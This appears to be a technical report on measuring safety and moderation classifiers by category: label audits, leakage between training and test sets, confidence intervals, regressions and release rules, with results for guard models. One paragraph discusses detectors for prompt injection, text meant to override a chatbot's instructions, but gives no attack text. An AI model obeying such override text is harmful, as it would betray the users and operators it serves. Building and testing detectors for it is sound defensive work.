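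Markov and colleagues describe a way to audit labels in rare categories. For each category, an expert auditor regularly checks 10 items that annotators labelled as violating and 10 items that the model scored above 50%. The first group shows whether annotators are marking permitted content as violating. The second contains likely violations that annotators may have labelled as permitted, so it helps estimate how many they overlook. The team treats the auditor's labels as correct and calculates the annotators' F1 score for that category. If the score is low, the team can retrain them on it.

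Twenty items are enough to notice a serious problem but not to rule out a moderate one. If a tenth of the "violating" labels in a category were wrong, a random sample of 10 would contain no errors about 35% of the time. The audit also can't find a violation that the annotator labelled as permitted and the model scored below 50%. This mistake is particularly harmful in a test set because it counts one of the classifier's misses as a correct decision.

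OpenAI's team ran a second check on its training data that could catch some of these mistakes. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the label and audited a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the audited items had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. The team also met regularly to discuss borderline cases and added its decisions to the instructions, so that annotators would label similar cases consistently.

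### Keeping related inputs together

Developers usually split a labelled set into one part for training and a held-out part for testing, and often a third for choosing the threshold. If they split it at random, "Nice place. Shame if something happened to it" might go into training, while "Nice shop. Shame if anything happened to it" goes into the test. The classifier could get the second right just because it closely resembles the first. Researchers call this leakage, and it makes a classifier look much better at generalising than it is.

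*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) is an extreme example. It studies classifiers that detect text meant to override a chatbot's instructions, using inputs made from shared templates. With a random split, the classifier was 100% accurate, but 70.1% of the test inputs began with the same 50 characters as a training input, and every type of attack in the test also appeared in training. The classifier's limits became visible when the researchers withheld three types of attack from training.

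The remedy is to split the data by scenario family, so that all inputs from one template, source or idea go into the same set. *RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026) does this with paraphrases, assigning each original text to training or testing and putting its paraphrases in the same set. On a small test set split this way, standard moderation systems that retrieve labelled examples caught 44% of the content they should have flagged, and the paper's own system caught about 56%. No test input was a paraphrase of a training input, so recognising such paraphrases can't explain the improvement.

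What counts as a family depends on how the team built the set:

- *Do Encoders Suffice?* concerns classifiers that judge chatbots' replies. Since 16 chatbots answered the same questions, *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) keeps all the replies to a question together.
- *Not Safe for All* (2026) keeps each image request with its five versions in other dialects, and balances the split across 20 safety categories.
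- *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) puts contrast pairs, rewrites and near-duplicates into the same group.

Teams can look for leaks by measuring how many short sequences two texts share, but a good paraphrase may share very few with the original. It is safer to record each input's origin when someone writes or collects it.

Grouping scenarios by the wrong shared feature can leave most of the leakage between training and test data in place. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested a detector on requests that came with images. When the researchers grouped the data by the text of the request, the detector caught 88.0% of unsafe cases. But different requests shared the same images, so images from training also appeared in the test, and a check for repeated text would have missed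 this. When they grouped the data by image, the detector caught 29.9%.

Splitting by family still leaves the same patterns in both the training and test sets. Each might contain a countdown threat, for example, written independently of the other. This split is a fair test of how the classifier handles new examples of known patterns. To test how it handles patterns that nobody listed, developers have to keep a whole pattern out of training, such as every countdown threat. The second test is usually harder, and it is closer to what happens when users invent a new kind of threat.

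### Categories and linguistic form

A reasonable objection to organising all this work by category is that categories follow policy headings, while a classifier's errors may depend more on how people write than on which rule they break. Perspective's accuracy on hate speech ranged from 3.8% to 100% depending on the form of the sentence, so a single error rate for "hate" is not very informative. A classifier that can't handle quotation might wrongly flag a quoted threat for the same reason that it flags a quoted slur. Its developers would then do better to work on quotation than on hate and threats separately.

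Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and examined about 2,000 of the services' errors. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the recorded causes of misses, depending on the service. Among false alarms, neutral statements that mentioned a group accounted for 6% to 27%, and quoting or answering hate accounted for 6% to 9%.

Error rates also depend on which group a text mentions and which language it is in. On one test set, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 permitted texts (92.5%), compared with 39% of permitted texts across the whole set. In the multilingual tests, Röttger and colleagues found that one model correctly classified 10.3% of Arabic texts that quoted hate speech to denounce it, and 61.4% of Polish ones. The model probably flags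 Polish text less often in general, which would explain part of the gap, since it also caught a smaller share of explicit hatred in Polish than in Arabic.

It helps to label each case in several ways. The shop comment could have the category "threats", the form "false concern", the target "business owner" and the language "English", plus a code for its scenario family. Developers can then calculate error rates by any of these labels. They need to use the same names for forms in every category, or they won't notice that quotations cause false alarms in both hate and threats. They still need the category, because the correct label depends on that category's policy.

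Recording a case's form while writing it is easier than working it out later. Hartmann and colleagues had two people independently judge the causes of the services' errors, and their agreement (kappa) was only about 0.6. Extra labels also divide the set into small groups. HateCheck has 140 cases of explicit strong hatred, or 20 for each of its seven protected groups, so one changed verdict moves a group's accuracy on these cases by five percentage points.

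## Measuring a category before and after a change

When a test has only a few cases in each category, a higher score after a change may be due to chance. To tell whether a category has improved, developers need to run the old and new classifiers on the same held-out cases, count false positives and false negatives, and estimate how much of the difference chance could explain.

### Two error rates at the threshold in use

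For each category, the basic measurements are recall on the violating cases and the false positive rate on the contrast cases. Developers should report these separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which type of error a classifier makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. A platform that replaced Llama with OLMo would see its accuracy rise from 54% to 68%, even though it would miss far more harmful items.

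Recall and the false positive rate should both be measured at the threshold the live system uses. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a related version without changing the classifier or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, so checking recall alone would have suggested a large improvement. But the classifier had become no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as the area under its curve of recall against false positive rate fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911.

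To correct the false positive rate, Shire and Kim scored a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated system and moved the threshold so that the system again flagged 1% of them. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study, without any new labels.

It therefore makes sense to compare the old and new classifiers twice. Comparing them at their actual thresholds shows what users will experience. Comparing them at thresholds that give the same false positive rate shows whether the new classifier separates the two kinds of content better. In both cases, developers should choose the thresholds on data outside the test set, or the results will look better than they should.

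### Ranking ability

The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a classifier ranks violating inputs above permitted ones, regardless of the threshold. One common way to calculate it is to sort the test inputs from highest to lowest score and, at each violating input, calculate the precision so far, meaning the share of inputs down to that point that violate the policy. The area is the average of these values.

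Suppose three of ten inputs are violations, and the classifier ranks those three first, second and fifth. The precision at these ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which averages 0.87, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

On a large test set, a classifier that assigned scores at random would get an area under the precision-recall curve close to the share of violating inputs. An area of 0.6 is therefore poor on a set where half the inputs violate the policy, but very good on one where 1% do. Developers can compare the areas of an old and a new classifier on the same test set, but comparing areas from sets with different proportions of violations is misleading. The area also includes thresholds that nobody would use, so it can rise even if the classifier does no better at the threshold in use.

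### Averages that hide a category

A team with many categories will want a single number for each version. Two common ways to get one are to pool all the inputs, which gives common categories more weight, and to average the rates for each category, which gives every category the same weight. The numbers below are invented.

| Category | Violating cases | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
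| Harassment | 800 | 640 (80%) | 720 (90%) |
| Violence | 150 | 120 (80%) | 126 (84%) |
| Self-harm | 50 | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| Average over inputs | 1,000 | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Average over categories | | 83.3% | 78.0% |

The average over inputs rises by seven points even though the classifier now misses 20 of the 50 self-harm cases, up from 5. The average over categories falls, so the team can at least see that something is wrong.

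An F1 score pooled over inputs can differ widely from one averaged over categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) measured how well guard models identify the category of harm. Llama Guard 3 had a pooled F1 of 13.8 and a category average of 3.9, which suggests that it did worse on the rarer categories.

Averaging over categories can hide a decline too. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples to their public training data and measured the area under the precision-recall curve for eight categories on OpenAI's traffic. Seven categories improved and the mean rose from 0.38 to 0.46, but the score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. A team therefore needs to check every category before it releases a new version.

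### How certain a rate is

Suppose a classifier catches 45 of 50 violating cases, so its measured recall is 90%. A different 50 cases of the same kind might have given 84% or 94%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method whose ranges contain the true recall about 95% of the time.

The usual textbook interval works badly for small test sets, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a classifier gets every case right, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if there were no uncertainty at all. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

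$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

A classifier that catches 45 of 50 violations has a measured recall of 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 79% to 96%. If it catches 450 of 500, the measured recall is the same, but the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%. With this result, 50 examples are too few to distinguish a classifier that misses one violation in five from one that misses one in twenty-five.

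Even a classifier that misses none of 300 independent test cases could have a true miss rate near 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. In general, when a test finds no misses in $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly $3/n$.

### Why related inputs count for less

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which inputs from one scenario family are not. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

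$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs in each family, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the results within a family agree. If $\rho$ is 0, the inputs can be treated as independent. If $\rho$ is 1, the classifier gets each family either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the extra inputs add no information.

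Suppose 500 violating inputs come from 50 families of 10, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the set is equivalent to about 91 independent inputs. If the classifier catches 90% of the set, the confidence interval is about 82% to 95%, which is closer in width to the interval for 50 independent inputs than to the interval for 500.

Miller (2024) measured this effect with Anthropic's models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. One test had 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) 1.88 times as large. That corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large.

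Teams can avoid estimating $\rho$ themselves by using Miller's formula for grouped data, or by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole families and measuring how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the second method with paraphrases, drawing whole questions so that all versions of a question stay together. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

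Neither method makes up for having very few families. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even intervals that accounted for grouping were unreliable on small test sets. A team with time to write 100 more threats would usually learn more from 100 new ideas than from ten versions of each of ten ideas.

### Corrections and regressions

Comparing two overall rates discards useful information if both classifiers were run on the same inputs. Suppose the old classifier catches 400 of 500 violating cases in the threats category and the new one catches 420. The table shows how the individual verdicts might have changed.

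| | New classifier catches it | New classifier misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier caught it | 380 | 20 |
| Old classifier missed it | 40 | 60 |

The new classifier made 40 corrections and 20 regressions. Most teams would prefer 20 corrections and no regressions, which would give the same net gain.

Regressions are common even when a model improves overall. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy.

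*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in text classification. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, switching to a larger model raised accuracy by 0.35 points but caused regressions on 2.82% of the test cases. Retraining the original model with only a different random seed caused regressions on 2.3% to 4.2% of cases across four tasks. Some regressions after a change to one category may therefore come from retraining itself rather than from the change. A team can check by retraining the old version a few times with different seeds and counting the regressions.

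Small gains need particularly careful checking, since *MUSCLE* (2024) found more regressions in language-model updates that improved performance less. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals that might predict regressions without labelled cases, such as the new model's confidence. They used multiple-choice, maths and coding questions, and no signal worked best across all the tasks and updates. They also define the regression rate differently, as a share of the cases the old model got right. In the threats example, the 20 regressions are 4% of all the cases but 5% of those the old model got right, so a team should state which definition it uses.

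Developers can reduce regressions during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for differing from the old model's output, with a heavier penalty on images the old model had classified correctly. Regressions fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the new model's overall error rate barely changed (30.3% and 30.5%).

McNemar's test estimates whether the difference between corrections and regressions could be chance. It ignores the 440 cases whose result stayed the same. If the change made no real difference, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to be a correction or a regression. With $b$ corrections and $c$ regressions, the test statistic is

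$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(40 - 20)^2}{60} \approx 6.7$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A value of 6.7 or more would occur about 1% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. Someone who treated the two recall figures as coming from separate sets of 500 cases would get a probability of about 10% and might call the result inconclusive. With 70 corrections and 50 regressions, recall would have risen by the same four points, but the statistic would be only 3.3. The formula is an approximation, so developers should use an exact version of the test when few verdicts change.

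The team should run the same test on the contrast cases, where a correction means that the old classifier raised a false alarm and the new one did not. If the new classifier improves on the violating cases and gets worse on the contrast cases, it may just have a lower effective threshold. McNemar's test assumes independent cases, so if most of the 40 corrections came from two templates, the test would greatly overstate the evidence. In that case, the team should use the version of Miller's method that accounts for both paired results and families of related cases.

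### Testing many categories

A team that tests 20 categories at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive result if nothing has changed and the tests are independent ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Testing both error rates in every category doubles the number of tests.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if its probability under chance is below 0.25%. Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The threats result, at about 1%, would fail if it were the smallest of 20 probabilities, but would pass if the team had named threats in advance as the category it was trying to improve, because that would be a single planned test.

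The same issue arises when a team compares several candidate classifiers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about rank require pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, grouped inputs and multiple tests together.

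These corrections reduce the risk of reporting an improvement that isn't real, but they also make it harder to detect that a category has become worse. Missing a decline could be a more serious mistake. If self-harm recall drops and the drop is significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the corrected one, the team should collect more self-harm cases before releasing the classifier.

### From test results to live precision

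Test sets usually contain far more violations than real traffic does, so precision on a test set can be much higher than precision in use. To estimate live precision, a team needs the prevalence $\pi$, the share of all traffic that violates the policy in that category:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi)F}$$

Here $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate. The 0.04% of OpenAI's prompts that involved self-harm is 400 per million. A classifier with 90% recall would flag 360 of them. With a 1% false positive rate, it would also flag about 10,000 permitted prompts, so only about 3.5% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 26%.

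The next table applies the same error rates to other categories, using each category's share of the random samples that Markov and colleagues took from OpenAI's traffic.

| Category | Share of prompts | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 58% | 93% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 33% | 83% |
| Self-harm | 0.04% | 3.5% | 26% |
| Threatening hate | 0.017% | 1.5% | 13% |

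A false positive rate that is tolerable for sexual content would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms about threatening hate. Prevalence is also hard to estimate. Another random sample in the same paper contained 0.09% self-harm, more than twice as much. At that prevalence, precision at a 1% false positive rate would be 7.5% instead of 3.5%. That sample appears to have had about 6,000 prompts, so the 0.09% is probably only five or six prompts.

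The false positive rate in this formula has to be the rate on ordinary permitted traffic. Using the rate on contrast cases would greatly underestimate precision. Suppose 1% of permitted prompts are contrast cases, which resemble violations, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is then about 0.3%, and its precision for self-harm is about 11%. Two thirds of the false positives come from contrast cases, so reducing errors on them could still improve precision a lot.

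Confirming a low false positive rate also takes many permitted inputs. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 random permitted inputs with no false positives. The final check has to be precision measured on live traffic, since both prevalence and error rates may differ from the estimates.

### A release rule

A release rule sets the results a new classifier must achieve before it replaces the old one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a guard model from the Chinese security company Sangfor. The company deploys a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new type of content and no earlier type has lost more than 5 points. If the new score is below 90, the system generates new training data. Anything in between goes through another stage of training.

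This rule is clear and covers old content as well as new, but it has two weaknesses. F1 doesn't show whether misses or false alarms have increased. Because the rule compares each version only with the one before, a type of content could also lose a few points with each update and still pass. This doesn't seem to have happened to the earlier types over Sangfor's six updates, and Ming and colleagues publish every version's scores, so readers can check.

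*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber also sets its thresholds in advance. A new policy for its guard model has to pass on three separate test sets: clear-cut cases that it should never get wrong, difficult and adversarial cases, and samples of live traffic. These sets can't include the examples that prompted the change. A person has to approve every release, and Uber can restore the previous version if a problem appears.

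A rule for individual categories might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Self-harm | Threats | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum recall | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Maximum false positive rate, contrast cases | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Maximum false positive rate, ordinary permitted content | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Maximum regressions, share of violating cases | 1% | 3% | 5% |

To allow for uncertainty, the team compares the minimum recall with the lower end of the confidence interval, and each maximum false positive rate with the upper end. A self-harm result of 45 out of 50 would fail because its interval starts at 79%. The new threats classifier in the earlier example would pass on recall, since 420 out of 500 gives an interval of about 81% to 87%. But its 20 regressions are 4% of the violating cases, so it would fail the rule even though it catches more threats than the old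 one.

Recall, the intervals and the number of regressions are measurements, but all the limits in the table are value judgements, which statistical tests can't settle. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a team would get about 28 false alarms for every self-harm prompt it caught. That may be a good trade-off if a flag shows the user a helpline number, but a terrible one if it closes their account. The limit on regressions treats a threat that the classifier used to catch as more important than one it has always missed, perhaps because moderators have come to rely on the classifier to catch it. Someone who cares only about the total number of missed threats would release the new classifier.

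## How much current classifiers differ from one category to the next

Comparisons of safety classifiers often give each classifier a single score. A chart from the testing company Artificial Analysis, made in partnership with NVIDIA, plots guard models by average F1 and speed. This is a reasonable way to rule out slow or weak models, but a model with a respectable average F1 can still miss three quarters of threats.

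### Fourteen guard models on eight categories

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 prompts from four public datasets. They sorted the violating prompts into eight categories and measured each model's recall in each. The table shows five of the models and five of the categories.

| Model | All categories | Self-harm | Violence | Harassment | Profanity | Threats |
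|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 57.2% | 43.1% | 67.6% |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 88.4% | 84.1% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 23.8% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 41.6% | 18.6% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 18.6% | 12.1% | 20.5% |

DuoGuard and EthicalEye have similar overall recall, but they catch very different content. EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language, was the best of the 14 models on harassment and profanity and one of the worst on violence. Running both would catch at least as much in every category as running either one alone, but it would also produce both sets of false alarms.

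Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard ranked first, but it also flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. The researchers counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Counting them as safe would have lowered its recall to 46.8% and its rank to tenth.

False positive rates can't be calculated for each category, because the study's safe prompts aren't divided into categories. A developer therefore can't tell whether Qwen Guard caught 72.6% of the threats by recognising threats or by flagging anything hostile.

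### Hard categories and hard test sets

On average, the 14 models caught 78% of the self-harm prompts but only 43% of the threats. Some of this gap probably comes from the datasets. All 173 self-harm prompts come from BeaverTails, which has human labels. Most of the threats come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text where items count as unsafe if Perspective gave them a high enough toxicity score. Eleven of the 14 models had lower recall on RealToxicityPrompts than on BeaverTails, and Llama Guard's fell from 63.1% on BeaverTails to 22.0%.

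The automatic labels may account for some of the misses. Each label depends on the average toxicity of a prompt and the text that originally followed it, so a guard model that read only the prompt could be marked wrong for missing toxicity in the text that followed.

Another study ranks the categories differently. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared a new guard model from the company Reflection with seven others on 14 categories, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. The best competing model caught 58.3% of violating requests about violence, the second-lowest such figure among the 14 categories, even though violence was one of the easiest categories in the other study. The strict limit on false alarms lowers all the figures but doesn't obviously explain the different order. A more likely reason is that Reflection deliberately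 included borderline requests.

Iris's catch rate for violating requests ranged from 61.1% for chemical weapons to 88.3% for coercive control. Reflection wrote the policy, built the test and trained the model, so I would not put much weight on Iris's lead over the others. Small differences within a category are also uncertain. On chemical weapons requests, Iris trailed the best competitors by 4.5 points, which is 7 requests out of 157. It caught 91.7% of harmful chatbot replies about chemical weapons, so a single score for that category would combine two quite different results.

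### Categories a policy never covered

A classifier may score badly on a category because it detects that content poorly or because its policy never covered it. The results on Poly-Guard, the test set that Kang and colleagues generated from written policies, include examples of both. They tested 19 guard models and published F1 scores for 12 parts of the test set's eight areas. The last column below gives the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a model's 12 scores typically are from their mean.

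| Model | Social messaging | Finance | Data protection (GDPR) | Cybersecurity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 88.0 | 11 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 6.0 | 83.5 | 23 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46.7 | 46.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 2 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 8 |

A low standard deviation is only desirable if the scores are high. Llama Guard 3 (1B) has the most even results in the table, but its precision is close to 50% throughout. On a balanced test set, where half the items violate the policy, flagging items at random would also give about 50% precision.

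Azure scores zero on finance because its built-in categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, none of which covers insider trading. Llama Guard's decline on data protection is harder to explain by missing categories. Version 4 has a privacy category, although the GDPR also covers much that the category doesn't, such as how companies store data. A team that upgraded from version 2 to version 4 would gain 12 points on social messaging and lose 58 on data protection.

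ShieldGemma is a family of guard models from Google. *PAM* (2025) lists the four types of harm it covers: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Hu tested the 9B version on BeaverTails, which has 14 types, including privacy violations and financial crime, and found that it missed most of the violations. This result alone doesn't show how well ShieldGemma detects the four types it covers.

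The study by Harsh and colleagues reports each category separately. The smaller 2B version of Google's classifier caught 16.5% of harassment, one of the four types of content it is meant to detect, and 14.4% of profanity, which is outside those four. The scores are almost the same, but only the harassment score is evidence that the model performs badly at its intended task. That evidence is imperfect, because the dataset may define harassment differently from Google.

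Sometimes the test setup causes a low score. On one set of hate speech tests, *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) measured an F1 of 0.74 for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 0.92 for the moderation models it tested. It attributes the gap to the low probabilities ShieldGemma gives when a single prompt contains several policies. *PAM* chose the ShieldGemma thresholds that maximised F1 on training data, which were 0.14 for the 2B version and 0.17 for the 9B, far below the usual 0.5. Kang and colleagues relied on the models' yes-or-no verdicts, and the 2B version caught only 2.6% of violations in social messaging. A lower threshold might have raised that figure a lot.

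Researchers can test a classifier on a category it lacks. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested image classifiers on hate speech and stereotypes, although two of the classifiers had no such category. It therefore used each classifier's highest score from any category, which measures whether the classifier would have flagged the image at all. This suits a platform that blocks everything it flags, but it can credit a classifier with detecting hateful content when the classifier flagged the image for violence.

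Developers need to know why a classifier missed a threat, because better training examples won't help if the classifier's policy excludes that kind of content. A table of category scores should therefore mark which categories each classifier's policy covers.

### Errors in opposite directions

In Hu's study, Llama-3.1-8B mostly raised false alarms and OLMo-2-7B mostly missed harmful content. Their error rates are averages over seven test sets, each with roughly 100 harmless and 100 harmful items. The results for individual test sets are more complicated. Each cell below gives the false positive rate followed by the miss rate.

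| Model | BeaverTails (14 harms) | XSTest (harmless look-alikes) | Aegis (broad harms) | ToxiGen (remarks about groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% / 13% | 97% / 0% | 83% / 3% | 94% / 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7% / 94% | 9% / 16% | 41% / 21% | 1% / 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% / 38% | 36% / 0% | 65% / 4% | 61% / 0% |

Llama flags too much on every set. OLMo usually flags too little, but on Aegis it has more false alarms than misses. Mistral flags too much on three of these sets and too little on BeaverTails. A developer who lowered Mistral's threshold to catch more harms in BeaverTails would probably get even more false alarms on remarks about groups.

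Whether a model mostly flags harmless items or mostly misses harmful ones also depends on the prompt. Each model chose between two lettered answers, one to flag the item and one to leave it. Hu swapped the letters for four models on three test sets, and the main type of error changed in 4 of the 12 comparisons. On a set of moral judgements, Gemma-2-9B flagged 26% of harmless items and missed 6% of harmful ones before the swap, then flagged 4% and missed 46% after it. A model's apparent strictness may therefore come from its prompt as much as from the model itself. Hu ran this check only on general-purpose language models, and dedicated guard models may be more stable.

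### Posts that break several rules

A comment that uses a national stereotype to insult a politician breaks rules on both insults and prejudice, but many test sets would give it only one label. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,400 texts that can each have several labels. Of the 980 violating texts, 81% break more than one rule.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when the researchers pooled all the labels and 0.54 when they averaged over categories. It did well on common violations such as insults (575 labels) and worse on rare ones such as drug abuse (34 labels). Most of the models seldom flagged harmless texts, but they often named only some of the violations in harmful ones.

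A language model created many of the texts by merging simpler ones, so the 81% does not estimate how often real posts break several rules. The average over categories is also less certain than the pooled score, because the rare categories have so few examples. But the 25-point gap is large, and it is in the direction we would expect if models detect the most obvious violation and miss the others.

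If a platform deletes a violating post whatever its category, the classifier needs to get only one category right. But if the platform offers help for self-harm and penalises harassment, a post that involves self-harm but is flagged only for harassment gets the wrong response. Ovalle and colleagues measured how often Iris flagged violations under any category and how often it flagged them under the right one. The figures were 86.5% and 74.0% for requests involving sexual content, and 76.4% and 66.4% for illegal activities. A team that sets a separate threshold or action for each category should use the lower figures.

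### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A classifier can flag a violating post because of something the policy doesn't cover. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* with three narrow criteria: offensive wording, the writer's harmful intent, and details that someone could follow to cause harm. Four language models judged the same texts under one criterion at a time. The table gives the models' recall on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, first for its usual combined label and then for each criterion.

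| Model | Combined label | Wording | Intent | Usable details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% | 33% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 92% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86% | 83% | 52% | 50% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 scored highest on the combined label and lowest on intent. Gemini's accuracy on intent was still 92%, because few of the comments met that criterion.

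Zhang and colleagues also tested models on texts for which two criteria require different verdicts. For example, a threat that contains no method violates the criterion on intent but not the one on usable details. A model gets credit only if both verdicts are right, so one that gives the same verdict for both criteria, based on how harmful the text seems overall, would score zero. The models did worst at separating intent from usable details, often giving the same verdict for both.

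The weak point of this study is its labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how neutral the author's stance is, and fixed cut-offs turned the scores into labels. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, these labels agreed with the original labels 86% of the time for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for usable details. Some of the apparent misses on intent may therefore be labelling errors by GPT-4.1. The results also vary a lot between datasets. Gemini's recall on intent was 80% on OpenAI's dataset and 16% on a set of real chatbot conversations.

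The problem is still serious for category scores. A classifier that reacts only to violent words could have high recall on blunt threats but miss the veiled threat under the shop photograph.

### Rankings under different definitions

Differences in how datasets and classifiers define a category also affect rankings. Fasching and Lelkes (*Model-Dependent Moderation*) compared seven moderation systems on hate speech and found that the outcome for the same content depended heavily on the system. Ding, Li and colleagues (*FlexGuard*) varied how strictly a test defined harm and found that models performed inconsistently as strictness changed.

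The 14-model study shows that changing the definition of "unsafe" can change a model's rank. Harsh and colleagues counted an item from RealToxicityPrompts as unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5, then repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. At 0.3, about 91% of the whole test set was unsafe, and at 0.7 only about 24% was. They conclude that the ranking is stable, and it is for the models with the highest recall. But Qwen Guard falls from first to tenth on F1 between those two cut-offs. Its verdicts are the same at both, but a model that flags many items gets a lower F1 when fewer items count as unsafe.

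One remedy is to relabel or filter every dataset to match a single policy. Ovalle and colleagues filtered ten public test sets this way. They used two language models, DeepSeek and GLM, to label each item under Reflection's policy, then removed the items where both models disagreed with the original label. This removed about 16% of the items, and nearly nine tenths of those removed had been labelled harmful. In HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, it removed 100 of 239 items.

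The next table shows the average F1 on requests before and after the filtering.

| Model | Original labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 0.819 (1st) | 0.874 (6th) |
| Iris | 0.816 (2nd) | 0.941 (2nd) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.779 (3rd) | 0.942 (1st) |
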